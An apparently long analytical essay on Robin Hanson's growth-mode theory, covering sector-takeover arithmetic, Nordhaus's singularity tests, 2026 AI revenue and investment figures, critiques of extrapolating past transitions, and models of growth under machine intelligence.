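A faster growth mode begins as a small part of an economy that is still growing at the old rate. Suppose a new sector produces 0.1% of output and grows 40% a year, while the rest of the economy grows 3% a year. The ratio of new output to old rises by a factor of 1.4/1.03, or about 1.36, every year. It starts at 1 to 999 and reaches 1 to 1 after a little more than 22 years.

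| Year | New sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| 15 | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 32% | 15% |
| 25 | 68% | 28% |
| 30 | 91% | 37% |

Each part of this economy grows at a constant rate. Total growth speeds up only because the fast part makes up a growing share of the economy. After ten years, total growth is still below 4%, which a statistician could easily attribute to a good year, but after twenty years it is 15%. Anyone who watched only the total would see a sudden break and might mistakenly look for an invention in year 15 to explain it.

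### When the fast sector wins

The plain sum assumes that neither sector affects the other. Hanson's preferred version allows for such effects by combining the new sector *x* and the old one *y* in a more general formula:

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. For any other value except zero, the growth rate of the total is still a weighted average of the two sectors' growth rates, and the weight on the new sector is:

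*w* = *x*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)

The ratio of the new sector's weight to the old one's is therefore (*x*/*y*)^*a*. If *a* is positive, this ratio rises as *x* outgrows *y*, and the economy's growth rate approaches that of the fast sector. If *a* is negative, the ratio falls, and the growth rate approaches that of the slow sector. House building is an example of the negative case. Houses need both bricks and bricklayers, so once bricks are plentiful, the number of bricklayers limits how many houses get built, and making bricks faster adds almost nothing.

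The formula also gives the length of a transition. As the new sector's weight rises from 10% to 90%, the ratio of its weight to the old sector's rises 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. The natural logarithm of this ratio rises each year by *a* times the gap between the two continuous growth rates, so the transition takes ln 81/(*a* × gap) years, or about 4.39/(*a* × gap). In the opening example the gap is 0.307, which gives the following times.

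| *a* | What happens to the fast sector's weight |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | Rises from 10% to 90% in 6 years |
| 1 | Rises from 10% to 90% in 14 years |
| 0.094 | Rises from 10% to 90% in 152 years |
| −1 | Falls from 90% to 10% in 14 years |

Hanson found that *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. With his fitted doubling times, these values give a transition of about 2,400 years for farming and 430 years for industry. Industry's transition was long almost entirely because *a* was low. If *a* had again been 2.4, the transition would have taken only about 17 years, because industry grew much faster than farming.

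Economists use the same formula for production, but with limits on *a*. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023) defines *a* as (*ε* − 1)/*ε*, where *ε* is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. Perfect substitutes have an *a* of 1, the highest value that any positive elasticity allows. Hanson's value of 2.4 therefore falls outside the standard production function. It implies that two sectors of equal size together produce only a third more than either would alone. Hanson explains this by saying that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. That is reasonable, but it means the formula describes crowding out rather than production.

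The industrial value of *a*, 0.094, is odd for a different reason. It implies that two equal sectors together produce about 1,600 times as much as either would alone, so the two terms cannot stand for industries whose output could be added up. Hanson's date for the industrial takeover, 2020, is the year when the new term gets half the weight in growth, and counting farms and factories could not confirm it.

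Hanson calls two inputs complements whenever *a* is below 1, so he describes industry as complementing farming. Economists usually call inputs gross complements only when *a* is below zero, when the slow sector comes to dominate. By that standard, Hanson's farming and industry are weak substitutes, with an elasticity of about 1.1. His value of *a* is so close to zero that a modest error in the data might change its sign, and he gives no margin of error.

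### Why the new sector did not grow earlier

As Roodman objected, Hanson's sum has every mode growing from the start. In the four-term fit, farming overtook hunting in 4700 BC, when each supported roughly four million people. Extended backwards from there, the farming curve shrinks to a single farmer by about 24,000 BC and to a fraction of a farmer before that. Something must have started the new sector, and some obstacle must have kept it from starting sooner.

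Hanson suggests that a new way of growing can take hold only once the economy reaches a minimum size. A mill that needs 50,000 customers to cover its costs, for example, cannot survive in a region of 5,000 people, however well its owner understands the machinery. In another version, an economy's chance of discovering the new way of growing rises with its size. The discovery then tends to come at about the same size of economy, though nobody could predict the year. Both versions are plausible, but Hanson can infer the minimum only from the growth record itself.

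Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, built a model in which the threshold follows from costs. People can make the same good in two ways. Family farms use land, labour and capital, while factories use only labour and capital. Productivity rises at a steady rate in both. A factory makes a profit only if its productivity *A* satisfies:

*A* > (*r*/*θ*)^*θ* · (*w*/(1−*θ*))^(1−*θ*)

Here *w* is the wage, *r* is the cost of hiring capital, and *θ* is capital's share of the factory's costs. The right-hand side is what one unit of output would cost if *A* were 1. As long as everyone works on farms, population growth absorbs every improvement, so the wage and the cost of capital stay the same. The right-hand side therefore stays constant while the left-hand side rises. If factory goods would at first cost four times their selling price, and *A* rises by 0.1% a year, factories take almost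 1,400 years to become profitable. Workers and capital then move into them, and living standards start to rise because land no longer limits output.

Hansen and Prescott call the transition "inevitable" as long as productivity grows and institutions do not block new technology. Their account fits the broad facts. Real wages in England were about the same in 1264 as in the second half of the eighteenth century, and British output per hour then rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989. Farmland in the United States was worth 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 but only 9% in 1990, as one would expect if production had moved to methods that need little land.

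The model challenges the idea that each mode needs its own way of creating knowledge. Output growth speeds up even though nothing special is invented at the time and productivity improves no faster than before. But this result depends on assuming that factory productivity rose steadily during the centuries before factories existed, when nobody could have observed it. The model also takes the growth of knowledge as given, so it can explain why a threshold exists but not why people reached it in the eighteenth century rather than a thousand years earlier. Trammell and Korinek describe a similar switch for robots that can do all human work. Even if robots never become cheaper to build, rising wages eventually make them worth building.

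### Why most fast sectors slow down

Some sector of the economy is nearly always growing at 40% a year, but hardly any of these sectors take over. Hanson observes that their growth almost always slows when they reach the limits of the whole economy. A small industry can double its workforce by hiring a few thousand people from elsewhere, but an industry that already employs a third of all workers can double only once more before too few workers are left to double again.

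A feedback loop does not guarantee a takeover either. In Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson gives the example of online tutorials, which teach skills that help people make better tutorials. Dense cities likewise produce inventions, including ways to build higher and make cities denser. He reckons there must be millions of such possible loops, but that growth has jumped only about five times since life began. A plausible feedback loop is therefore not enough to show that a particular sector will cause the next jump.

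Computing is the best modern example of a fast-growing sector that did not take over the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, Nordhaus (2017) estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. For more than seventy years, the quantity of computing therefore grew far faster than any mode in Hanson's table, while US productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and then slowed.

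A small, fast-growing sector can take over an economy only if people spend more on it in total as it gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves and people buy twice as much, computing's share of spending stays the same. If a sector's output grows 40% a year but its share of spending stays at 1%, it adds a constant 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. In Hanson's formula, a constant share corresponds to *a* = 0 and a rising share to a positive *a*.

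Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, used 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 to test whether goods gain or lose share of spending as their prices fall. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little share. This reduced overall growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but a sector taking over the economy would need its share to rise. Information technology's share did rise in every period he examined, though he found no consistent sign that falling prices were the reason.

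Trammell, in an interview with the research group Epoch AI, suggests that a good's share often rises and then falls. A new product is expensive and few people buy it. As the price drops, more people buy it and spending on it grows. Eventually people have about as much as they want, and further price cuts shrink its share, as has happened with food. If that pattern is general, an early rise in a sector's share is a poor guide to whether it will take over, because the share would rise at first either way.

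### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus also asked how statistics would change if information technology were about to take over production. In his model, machines and labour make everything, including more machines. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100% and growth rises without limit, because the economy increasingly consists of machines making better machines. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth per person falls towards zero. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year, growth looks ordinary for decades and then explodes after about 70 years.

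He derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of them, adds other measures and updates the results. The table shows its 1 July 2026 assessment.

| Sign of an approaching takeover | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous, elasticity close to 1 | Left out, too hard to estimate |
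| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | No | Left out, could go either way |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity is rising in ways that statistics miss | No | Left out, no regular estimates |

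Nordhaus defined the takeover as growth above 20% a year. His simulation reached that rate when capital's share of income passed 80%. At the rate the share was rising, it would not pass 80% until about 2100.

Of the twelve indicators that Stanford now follows, two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The researchers see "no decisive evidence" so far. They call an indicator strong if it is higher than 95% of simulations based on its behaviour before 2020, so about one in twenty would qualify by chance. But the simulations start from each indicator's level in 2010 and assume no further trend, so an indicator that kept rising as it had for years can count as evidence. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing rises that began well before modern AI, so they are weak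 evidence that AI is behind a change.

Trammell, who works on the Stanford project, compares the tests to a weather forecaster who looks out of the window to see whether it is raining. In the opening example, for instance, the new sector is only 2% of output ten years into a takeover, and no national total looks unusual. To get an earlier warning, the project tracks the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. If that share approached 100% for electronics, machines would be close to reproducing themselves without workers. Trammell says it has always been about half for semiconductors, and the project finds it flat or slightly falling for electronics as a whole.

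### The AI sector in late 2026

The AI developer OpenAI had annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Landymore, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). Its rival Anthropic had about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Both figures project recent sales over a full year. Together they equal 0.11% of the IMF's figure for world product in 2025, $118 trillion, which is almost exactly the share at which the opening example starts.

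The next table applies the plain sum to these two companies and the rest of the world economy, which grows 3% a year. It counts all the companies' revenue as their own output, which overstates their output.

| Yearly growth | Years until they add one percentage point to world growth | Years until they are half of world product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 103 |
| 40% | 10 | 22 |
| 100% | 3 | 10 |
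| 140% | 2 | 8 |

The last row is roughly Anthropic's recent pace. Its revenue run rate had just passed $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), so it grew by about a quarter in three months. Anthropic warns in its filing that this growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's revenue did not grow in October and November. A few months of sales, with one company growing at an annual rate of 140% and the other at zero, are too little evidence to narrow the table's range of 8 to 103 years.

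Investment in AI exceeds revenue and is already large relative to the economy. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres.

| Year | Spending by the five firms | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 51% |
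| 2025 | $381 billion | 69% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 98% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 44% |

Forecast spending for 2026 equals 0.64% of world product, though some of it is for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. If the spending kept doubling every year, it would exceed all of today's private investment in the United States within three years. To grow that much, it would have to take builders, electricity and savings from the rest of the economy, so the slowdown in the 2027 estimate is unsurprising.

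Wachter and Wachter infer from this spending that AI could make up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030. They reason that firms would not invest so much unless they expected productivity in the sector to rise about 2.7-fold, with a good chance of further jumps. The calculation is useful for estimating what investors must believe if they are acting sensibly, but it isn't evidence that they are right. It would give the same figures if firms were spending heavily for fear of falling behind their rivals.

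### Sales and what the sector adds

Only a sector's value added counts towards world product, and AI companies buy much of what they use from other firms. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and much of what its customers pay goes to data centres and chipmakers. Landymore reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. A firm losing that much may be paying its suppliers more than it receives from customers, which would make its value added negative before counting the value of the models it is training.

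Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips, accounts for a large part of the value added. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives the example of a chip that Nvidia pays $10,000 to have made in Taiwan. Nvidia sells it abroad to a server maker for $40,000, and an American data centre buys the finished product for $50,000. Nvidia's value added is $30,000. American statisticians subtract the full $50,000 as an import but record no export, because Nvidia never shipped the chip from the United States. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave Nvidia's share out of their figures, so the $30,000 is missing from every country's GDP and from world product.

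Epoch AI estimates that this omission has lowered measured growth in the United States by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. Nvidia earned around $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026, or 0.1% of world product, which is large for one company but far too small to hide a change of growth mode. If Nvidia's profits kept growing at their recent pace, by the end of 2028 the omission would lower measured American growth by almost two percentage points, which would make the statistics seriously misleading.

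The economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that the American AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and that its quality-adjusted output was growing by about 2,600% a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). They attribute this growth to more data centres, better chips and, above all, better algorithms. By simple arithmetic, a sector of that size growing 27-fold a year would overtake the rest of the world economy in less than two years. In 2026 alone it would add more than five percentage points to world growth, which the IMF expects to be 3.1% in total.

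The mistake is to combine a growth rate for quantity with a share of spending, which also depends on price. The price of a given amount of AI work has been falling nearly as fast as the total amount has been rising, so the sector's share of spending grows by much less than 27-fold. Some of the benefit may still go unrecorded, but Nordhaus pointed out that this matters mainly for things people buy for themselves. When a firm uses better AI to make something else, the gain should appear as higher productivity in that firm's industry, even if statisticians mismeasured the AI. Stanford's tracker shows no such rise so far, perhaps because firms are still learning to use AI, or because the tasks it cannot yet do are holding back the rest.

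Spending on AI has been rising while its price falls, as must happen for a sector to take over an economy. Spending on information technology also rose for decades as its price fell, without changing the economy's growth rate. For AI to take over, spending on it would have to keep rising as its price falls even when it makes up 5% or 10% of world product and further growth means replacing things that people now buy from one another.

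## Extrapolating from past modes to the next one

Hanson also argues that because world growth has jumped before, by similar factors and after similar numbers of doublings, it may jump again in the same way. This forecast doesn't depend on recent sales figures or a theory of AI. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to project growth modes into the future.

Hanson assumes that the jump in growth rate at each transition and the length of each era are new draws from fixed distributions, so each past value can serve as an estimate of the next one. He also has to assume that the economy is not already near a limit on how fast it can grow.

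### How fast the next mode would be

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson puts the past jumps at 60-fold to 250-fold and concludes that the world economy would soon double in "a week to a month". These figures don't quite agree, since a 15-year doubling time divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Getting roughly a week to a month requires the 6.3-year doubling time from his preferred fit.

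The size of the industrial jump also depends on the fit. It is about 60-fold if industry doubles output every 15 years and about 150-fold if it does so every 6.3 years. In his blog post *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson uses the larger figure and expects doubling "every few weeks or less". The next table shows what each past jump would imply if repeated.

| Fit | Jump repeated | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
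| Four-term sum | Foraging to farming, about 270-fold | 3 weeks |
| Four-term sum | Animal brains to foraging, about 150-fold | 5 weeks |
| Four-term sum | Farming to the unnamed term, 15-fold | 1 year |
| Four-term sum | Unnamed term to industry, 4-fold | 4 years |
| Three-term version | Any of its three jumps, 150- to 240-fold | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Hanson remarks on how precise the last estimate is, but that precision comes from leaving out the term that doubles every 58 years. The fits with and without that term describe the past almost equally well, and together they give a range of nine days to four years.

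At the slower end of the range that follows from a 15-year doubling time, the economy doubles every three months and grows 16-fold in a year. An economy that doubles every three weeks grows more than 100,000-fold. In a path Hanson drew with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the growth rate rises by about a twentieth in 2041, say from 5% to 5.3%, which few people would notice. By 2047 world product has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. He expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most. Even a mode that doubled output only every two years would end after forty years if it lasted for twenty doublings.

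### When it would arrive

The date depends on which past era the industrial one resembles, and on how one counts doublings. Hanson's paper gives ten dates.

| What is assumed to repeat | Fit | Date, if industry lasts as long as an earlier economic mode | Date, if it lasts as long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rise in world product that a mode causes | Four-term sum | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
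| The rise in world product that a mode causes | Three-term version | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| The growth of the new term after it takes over | Three-term version | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

The last two rows use the same curve. In the second row, Hanson counts everything industry has added to world product since it first appeared, which by 2000 was already more than farming or foraging had added. In the third, he counts only what it adds from 2020, when industry takes over in this fit, so by this count the industrial era has barely begun. The choice of starting date alone moves the forecast by about eighty or ninety years.

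Three of the ten dates had passed before Hanson published them. He treats this as a sign that a transition is overdue, but it could equally be a sign that the rule is wrong. His argument includes no limit on how late a transition can be before the forecast has failed.

Hanson's 2008 article gives a simpler count. Output doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so by this comparison too the next transition is late. The largest animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and Hanson says that 16 doublings under industry would put the next transition at around 2075. But six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098, and at the pace of recent years until about 2140. The 2075 date seems to assume that growth keeps speeding up towards the 6.3-year doubling time, which it has not done.

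### What the test on data to 1900 can show

Hanson checked his curves by using data up to 1900 to project growth by 2000. They projected 35-fold and 22-fold growth, and the actual figure was 37-fold. This is a fair test of whether the curves can extend a mode that is already under way, because the data already included the effect of railways, steelworks and telegraph cables on growth. It doesn't test whether past modes can predict the arrival of a new one, which the forecast requires.

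Suppose someone in 1700, before the last transition, had known Hanson's figures for foraging and farming and nothing about industry. In the four-term sum, foraging lasted 8.7 doublings. If farming had lasted as many, at 860 years each, it would have ended around AD 2780. If growth had then sped up by the same factor as in the previous transition, the economy would have doubled about every three years. In the same fit, farming lost its lead in 1730, and the economy now doubles every 15 years. The forecast would have put the transition about a thousand years too late and the growth after it nearly five times too fast.

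The error is small when measured in doublings, since farming lasted 7.5 doublings instead of the predicted 8.7. But a doubling took 860 years in the farming era and takes 15 now, so the same error today would put a forecast off by only a couple of decades. That forecast would look far more impressive, even though the method would be no better.

### Two completed eras

Only two economic modes have ended, and the length of the first is uncertain. If the estimate of its starting population is off by a factor of ten, it lasted about five or twelve doublings instead of nine. At 15 years per doubling, the difference between five and twelve shifts the forecast date of the next mode by about a century.

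The two eras could also easily have had similar lengths by luck. Suppose eras have no typical length, and each doubling carries the same chance of a transition, however many came before. Two transitions in 16 doublings suggest that this chance is about one in eight. Two eras would then be at least as close in length as seven and nine doublings about one time in eight, which is unusual but hardly remarkable. A transition would also never be overdue. Even after ten doublings of industry, the average wait would still be eight more, or 120 years.

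Brain growth supplies a third case, but only by changing what is measured. Palaeontological estimates have the mass of the largest animal doubling every 70 million years, and brain volume divided by the two-thirds power of body volume doubling every 50 million. Hanson adds 1/50 to two-thirds of 1/70 to get about 1/34, so the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. That makes 16 doublings over the 550 million years since animals became common in the fossil record. He says this isn't directly comparable with growth in world product. In 2008 he also suggested, more tentatively, an earlier era in which the universe was growing. Each added era measures growth in something different, which weakens the reason for thinking that the eras are the same kind of event.

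The similarity of the jumps also depends on which eras Hanson counts as modes. If the 58-year term is a real mode, the last two jumps were 15-fold and 4-fold, and one recent era lasted only about three doublings. He has reasons for treating that term as a flaw in the fit, but he chose the list of modes knowing the growth figures, so the similarity is partly due to his choices.

A reason to expect each era to last about the same number of doublings would most strengthen the extrapolation, but Hanson offers none. He writes that the number may be similar "for some as yet unknown reason". His idea that a new mode needs an economy of a certain minimum size explains why transitions don't happen sooner, but not why each threshold should be about the same number of doublings above the last. The minimum for factories might be a hundred or a million times the minimum for farms.

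### Extending a pattern when its causes change

Yudkowsky pressed this point in a 2008 blog debate, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), using the example of Moore's law, the steady rise in computing power per dollar. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended the curve well past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. But human engineers, thinking at human speed, had produced the trend. Yudkowsky saw no reason for chips to keep improving at the same pace if machines thinking a million times as fast took over the engineering. He argued that one can extend a trend for a few years while its causes stay in place, but not past a change in those causes.

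Economists have a similar rule for policy. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a past relation between inflation and unemployment might not hold after the central bank changes how it behaves, because people will revise the expectations that produced the relation.

Yudkowsky thought the record of past projects was a better guide than a detailed plan when a task was much like earlier ones, such as another software project, because planners are too optimistic. For something with new causes, he would reason from the causes and accept a vaguer answer. He could say that research by much faster minds should speed up progress, but not that a doubling time should halve. He then asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of exponentials didn't continue.

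Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. This is a much weaker claim than the precise doubling times suggest, and it narrowed the dispute somewhat. He had already listed among their points of agreement that long-term trends are suggestive but not strongly so. Even so, at least an even chance of continuing is generous for a pattern with two completed cases and no known mechanism.

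A decent reply to Yudkowsky is that every past transition also involved a change in causes, yet on Hanson's figures the jumps were broadly alike. If the pattern survived those changes, it might survive another. In comments on an earlier post, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, someone who appears to be Hanson had argued that a similarity that seems superficial to one person may look causal to another who knows the right concepts. That can be true, but the person who knows the concepts should then be able to name the cause. Hanson's best candidate is that innovations spread better, and he doubts that this would explain growth in an economy of emulated brains.

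### The forecast restated in 2023

In *AI Risk Again* (2023), written after ChatGPT appeared, Hanson returned to the forecast. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade. Output might then double every few months or faster, and another transition could follow within a year or two. He named an economy dominated by AI as the most likely cause, whether emulated brains or something stranger.

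In 2000 Hanson had expected a transition within a century. The wider window makes sense after two more decades without one, though he doesn't say how he arrived at it. He also predicts slower growth than "a week to a month", closer to what a 15-year doubling time implies. The growth record can't show what would cause the transition. Hanson chose AI for other reasons, including his estimate that a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months.

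The length of the transition matters more in this version because Hanson uses it to argue about safety. He thinks a decade would be plenty of time for the usual testing of large computer systems to reveal machines whose goals differ from their owners'. The pattern of past transitions doesn't clearly support one that long. In his preferred fit, the change to farming took about 1% of the previous doubling time and the change to industry took almost half. Applied to a doubling time of 15 years, those shares give two months and seven years. *Flexible Law Wins* gives about five years, and the path drawn for 2041 takes about three.

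In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic asks what rule allows anyone to extend such a trend. If the United States accidentally dropped a 100-megaton bomb on New York, people who wanted to know whether it would kill everyone on earth would work out the blast and its effects, not consult the length of past economic transitions. The critic suspects that people always reason this way first, and use a historical trend only if it roughly agrees with the answer they already have.

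The bomb example is a little unfair, since a bomb isn't a new way of producing things and Hanson never said his pattern covers every disaster. But to exclude the bomb, he has to judge what kind of event it is from how it works, and he would have to judge AI the same way before placing it in a series with farming. Someone, evidently Hanson, replied in the comments that the critic had only appealed to uncertainty and had offered no other basis for estimating rates. That is also true, since the critic argues from what a very capable machine could do, which doesn't give a growth rate.

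The choice of trend matters as much as the choice of method. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one guest points out that AI has so far automated only a very small share of the economy. Extending that trend, which the speaker calls the sort of thing Hanson likes to do, would put full automation centuries away, but neither guest accepts that conclusion.

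Forecasts based on AI itself predict slower growth than extrapolating from past modes does. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) quote people in the industry who expect anything from 10% a year to a doubling every year. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* describes an estimate, based on what industries buy from one another, that an economy with free labour could double about once a year. That would be the fastest growth in history, but only 15 times the industrial rate, which is a quarter of the smallest jump on Hanson's list.

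## Machine intelligence as a new way of producing knowledge

Past growth rates cannot show what would cause the next jump. The main argument for machine intelligence starts from causes instead, and someone who knew nothing about foragers or farmers could follow it:

1. The supply of skilled labour, including research, limits how fast the economy grows.
2. Machines could do that work.
3. People can build machines, and copy what the machines have learned, far faster than they can raise and educate more people.
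4. Output and knowledge would therefore grow at the pace of making and improving machines.

### Labour as the scarce input

Hanson was sceptical at first. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998), he argued that a single technology could make the world economy grow much faster only if it improved almost every kind of capital at once. Generating electricity almost for free would not be enough, because most of what consumers pay for electricity covers its transport. Computers were quickly getting cheaper, but training people to understand both computers and the work to be done with them was not.

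On 30 September, Hanson (1998) announced a candidate in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, which models an economy where machines can replace human workers. Nearly every investment needs labour, so cheap machine workers would meet the condition he had set in June. His 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum puts wages at about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and counts much of the rest as indirect payment for labour, such as profits that reflect an entrepreneur's earlier work. Manufacturing, by contrast, made up less than 10% of American GDP, so even a revolution in that sector would leave most of the economy unchanged.

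Labour's large share of income explains why machine workers could make the economy much bigger, but not why growth would stay high. In the standard production formula, if wages are two-thirds of income and the stock of equipment stays fixed, multiplying the number of workers by ten gives a one-time increase in output, to about 4.6 times its previous level. For growth to stay high, the workforce must keep expanding or knowledge must grow faster.

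Machines have also been taking over human work for two centuries without causing a jump in growth. Hanson explains this by comparing tasks to a landscape, where higher ground represents tasks at which humans have a larger advantage, and a rising sea covers the tasks that machines do better. Each task that machines take over displaces some workers and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. When mass-produced cars arrived in the 1920s, saddle makers lost income, but machinists and car designers gained. Growth jumps only when the sea reaches a wide plateau, where a small further rise covers a huge number of tasks. Hanson expected brain emulations to create such a plateau, because an emulation would be about as good as a person at most things. Today's AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so it may take over human work unevenly.

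### Hanson's growth model

Hanson expected growth to speed up once machines could do most mental work, for three reasons. Firms could add machine workers as fast as they needed them, which he thought could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and machine workers would become cheaper as quickly as computing does. A faster-growing economy would also use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster.

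Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, works out the first two effects in a formula. Output comes from labour, computers and all other capital, and investors put their money wherever it earns most. In slightly simplified notation, the economy's steady growth rate is:

growth = (*a* + *h*·*n* + *m*·*c*) / (1 − *k* − *m*)

Here *a* is the growth rate of general technology, *n* that of the human population, and *c* the rate at which computer prices fall. *h*, *m* and *k* measure how much human labour, machines and other capital contribute to output. At first, when machines are too expensive to replace people, *h* is 0.25 and *m* is 0.02. Once machines become cheap enough to take over human jobs, *h* falls to zero and *m* rises to 0.27.

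Hanson assumed that technology grows by 1% a year and population by 1.5%, that *k* is 0.5, and that computer prices halve every two years. The first four rows of the table follow his examples, and the last two apply his formula to slower falls in computer prices.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| People do all the jobs that need human intelligence | 4.3% | 16 years |
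| Machines do all jobs | 45% | 18 months |
| Machines do most jobs, but customers want people for some | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines do all jobs, and every input counts for 20% more | about 150% | under 6 months |
| Machines do all jobs, and computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 34 months |
| Machines do all jobs, and computer prices stay the same | 4.3% | 16 years |

The last row shows that if computers stopped getting cheaper, an economy of machine workers would grow no faster than the human economy did while computer prices were falling. Being able to make workers by investing still raises growth, since the human economy would grow by only 2.9% a year if computer prices stayed constant. But most of the jump to 45% comes from the falling price of computers. The model takes this fall as given and leaves out the work of discovering how to make better chips.

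Hanson also tried a version of his model in which technology improves with experience. Its results are very sensitive to small changes in human labour's contribution. When that contribution falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. Capital's share of American income has been rising for years without any such effect, which makes this version hard to rely on. Hanson preferred the simpler version because its assumptions were more conservative.

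In the model, Malthusian conditions return, with machines in place of people. The number of machine workers grows faster than output, so output per worker falls, and wages fall as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a human needs to live. People could still grow richer if they kept their share of the capital, and wages could even rise if customers still valued some services only when humans provided them.

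### Output from capital alone

Crawford reaches a similar result with a simpler formula. If machines replaced labour entirely, output would depend only on technology *A* and capital *K*:

output = *A* · *K*

In an economy that needs workers, adding equipment brings smaller and smaller gains, because each worker can use only so many machines. If machines do all the work, doubling the capital doubles output. Suppose each unit of capital produces *A* units of output a year, the economy saves a fraction *s* of its output, and a fraction *d* of its capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at the rate *sA* − *d*, which doesn't depend on population growth because production no longer requires people to be born and trained.

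Growth under this formula can still be slow. If a year's output is worth 40% of the capital that makes it, 25% of output is saved, and 5% of capital wears out each year, the economy grows by 5% a year. For the economy to double every year at the same savings rate, capital would have to produce about three times its own value annually. The formula matters because any improvement in *A* permanently raises the growth rate, whereas in an economy limited by labour it mainly raises the level of output. Crawford therefore expects growth to keep accelerating until technology reaches the best that physics allows, and then to continue at a constant rate for as long as the economy can add capital.

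Crawford expects the transition to take decades, because people still have to adapt AI to each use and reorganise their work around it. Engines were also slow to replace horses, which went on pulling ploughs and carriages for nearly two centuries after the first steam engines. He also cites limits suggested by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic: lack of data, the slowness of physical processes, the complexity of some problems, and social constraints.

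### What changes when machines hold the knowledge

Neither formula describes how machines would acquire or pass on knowledge, and that process is what would make AI a growth mode in Hanson's sense rather than just cheap labour.

The clearest difference is that a trained machine can be copied, while every human expert has to start from nothing. A surgeon's training takes decades, and most of the skill is lost when the surgeon retires. Hanson expected firms to train a few machines intensively and copy the best ones. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model to do a job that takes a person $200,000 of education to learn. That is far too expensive for one worker, but spread over a million copies it comes to $1,000 each, plus the cost of the computers that run them. Educating a million people would cost $200 billion. The copies can also start work as soon as there are computers to run them.

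Copying a model also transfers the kind of tacit skill that early mechanics could pass on only to their apprentices. A model's skills may be just as hard to put into words, but its owner can duplicate them without understanding them. Improved seed was similar, since any farmer who obtained it gained the benefit of generations of selection.

Exact copying preserves skills but doesn't improve them. In Henrich's model of toolmakers, skills improve only through imperfect copying, so AI workers that are copied exactly need another source of variation. Crawford describes how a firm could change its AI workers, test each change against a standard benchmark, and keep what works. Once training has fixed a mistake, no copy makes it again. Testing changes this way selects improvements faster than waiting for the next generation of apprentices, provided the benchmark measures what the firm wants.

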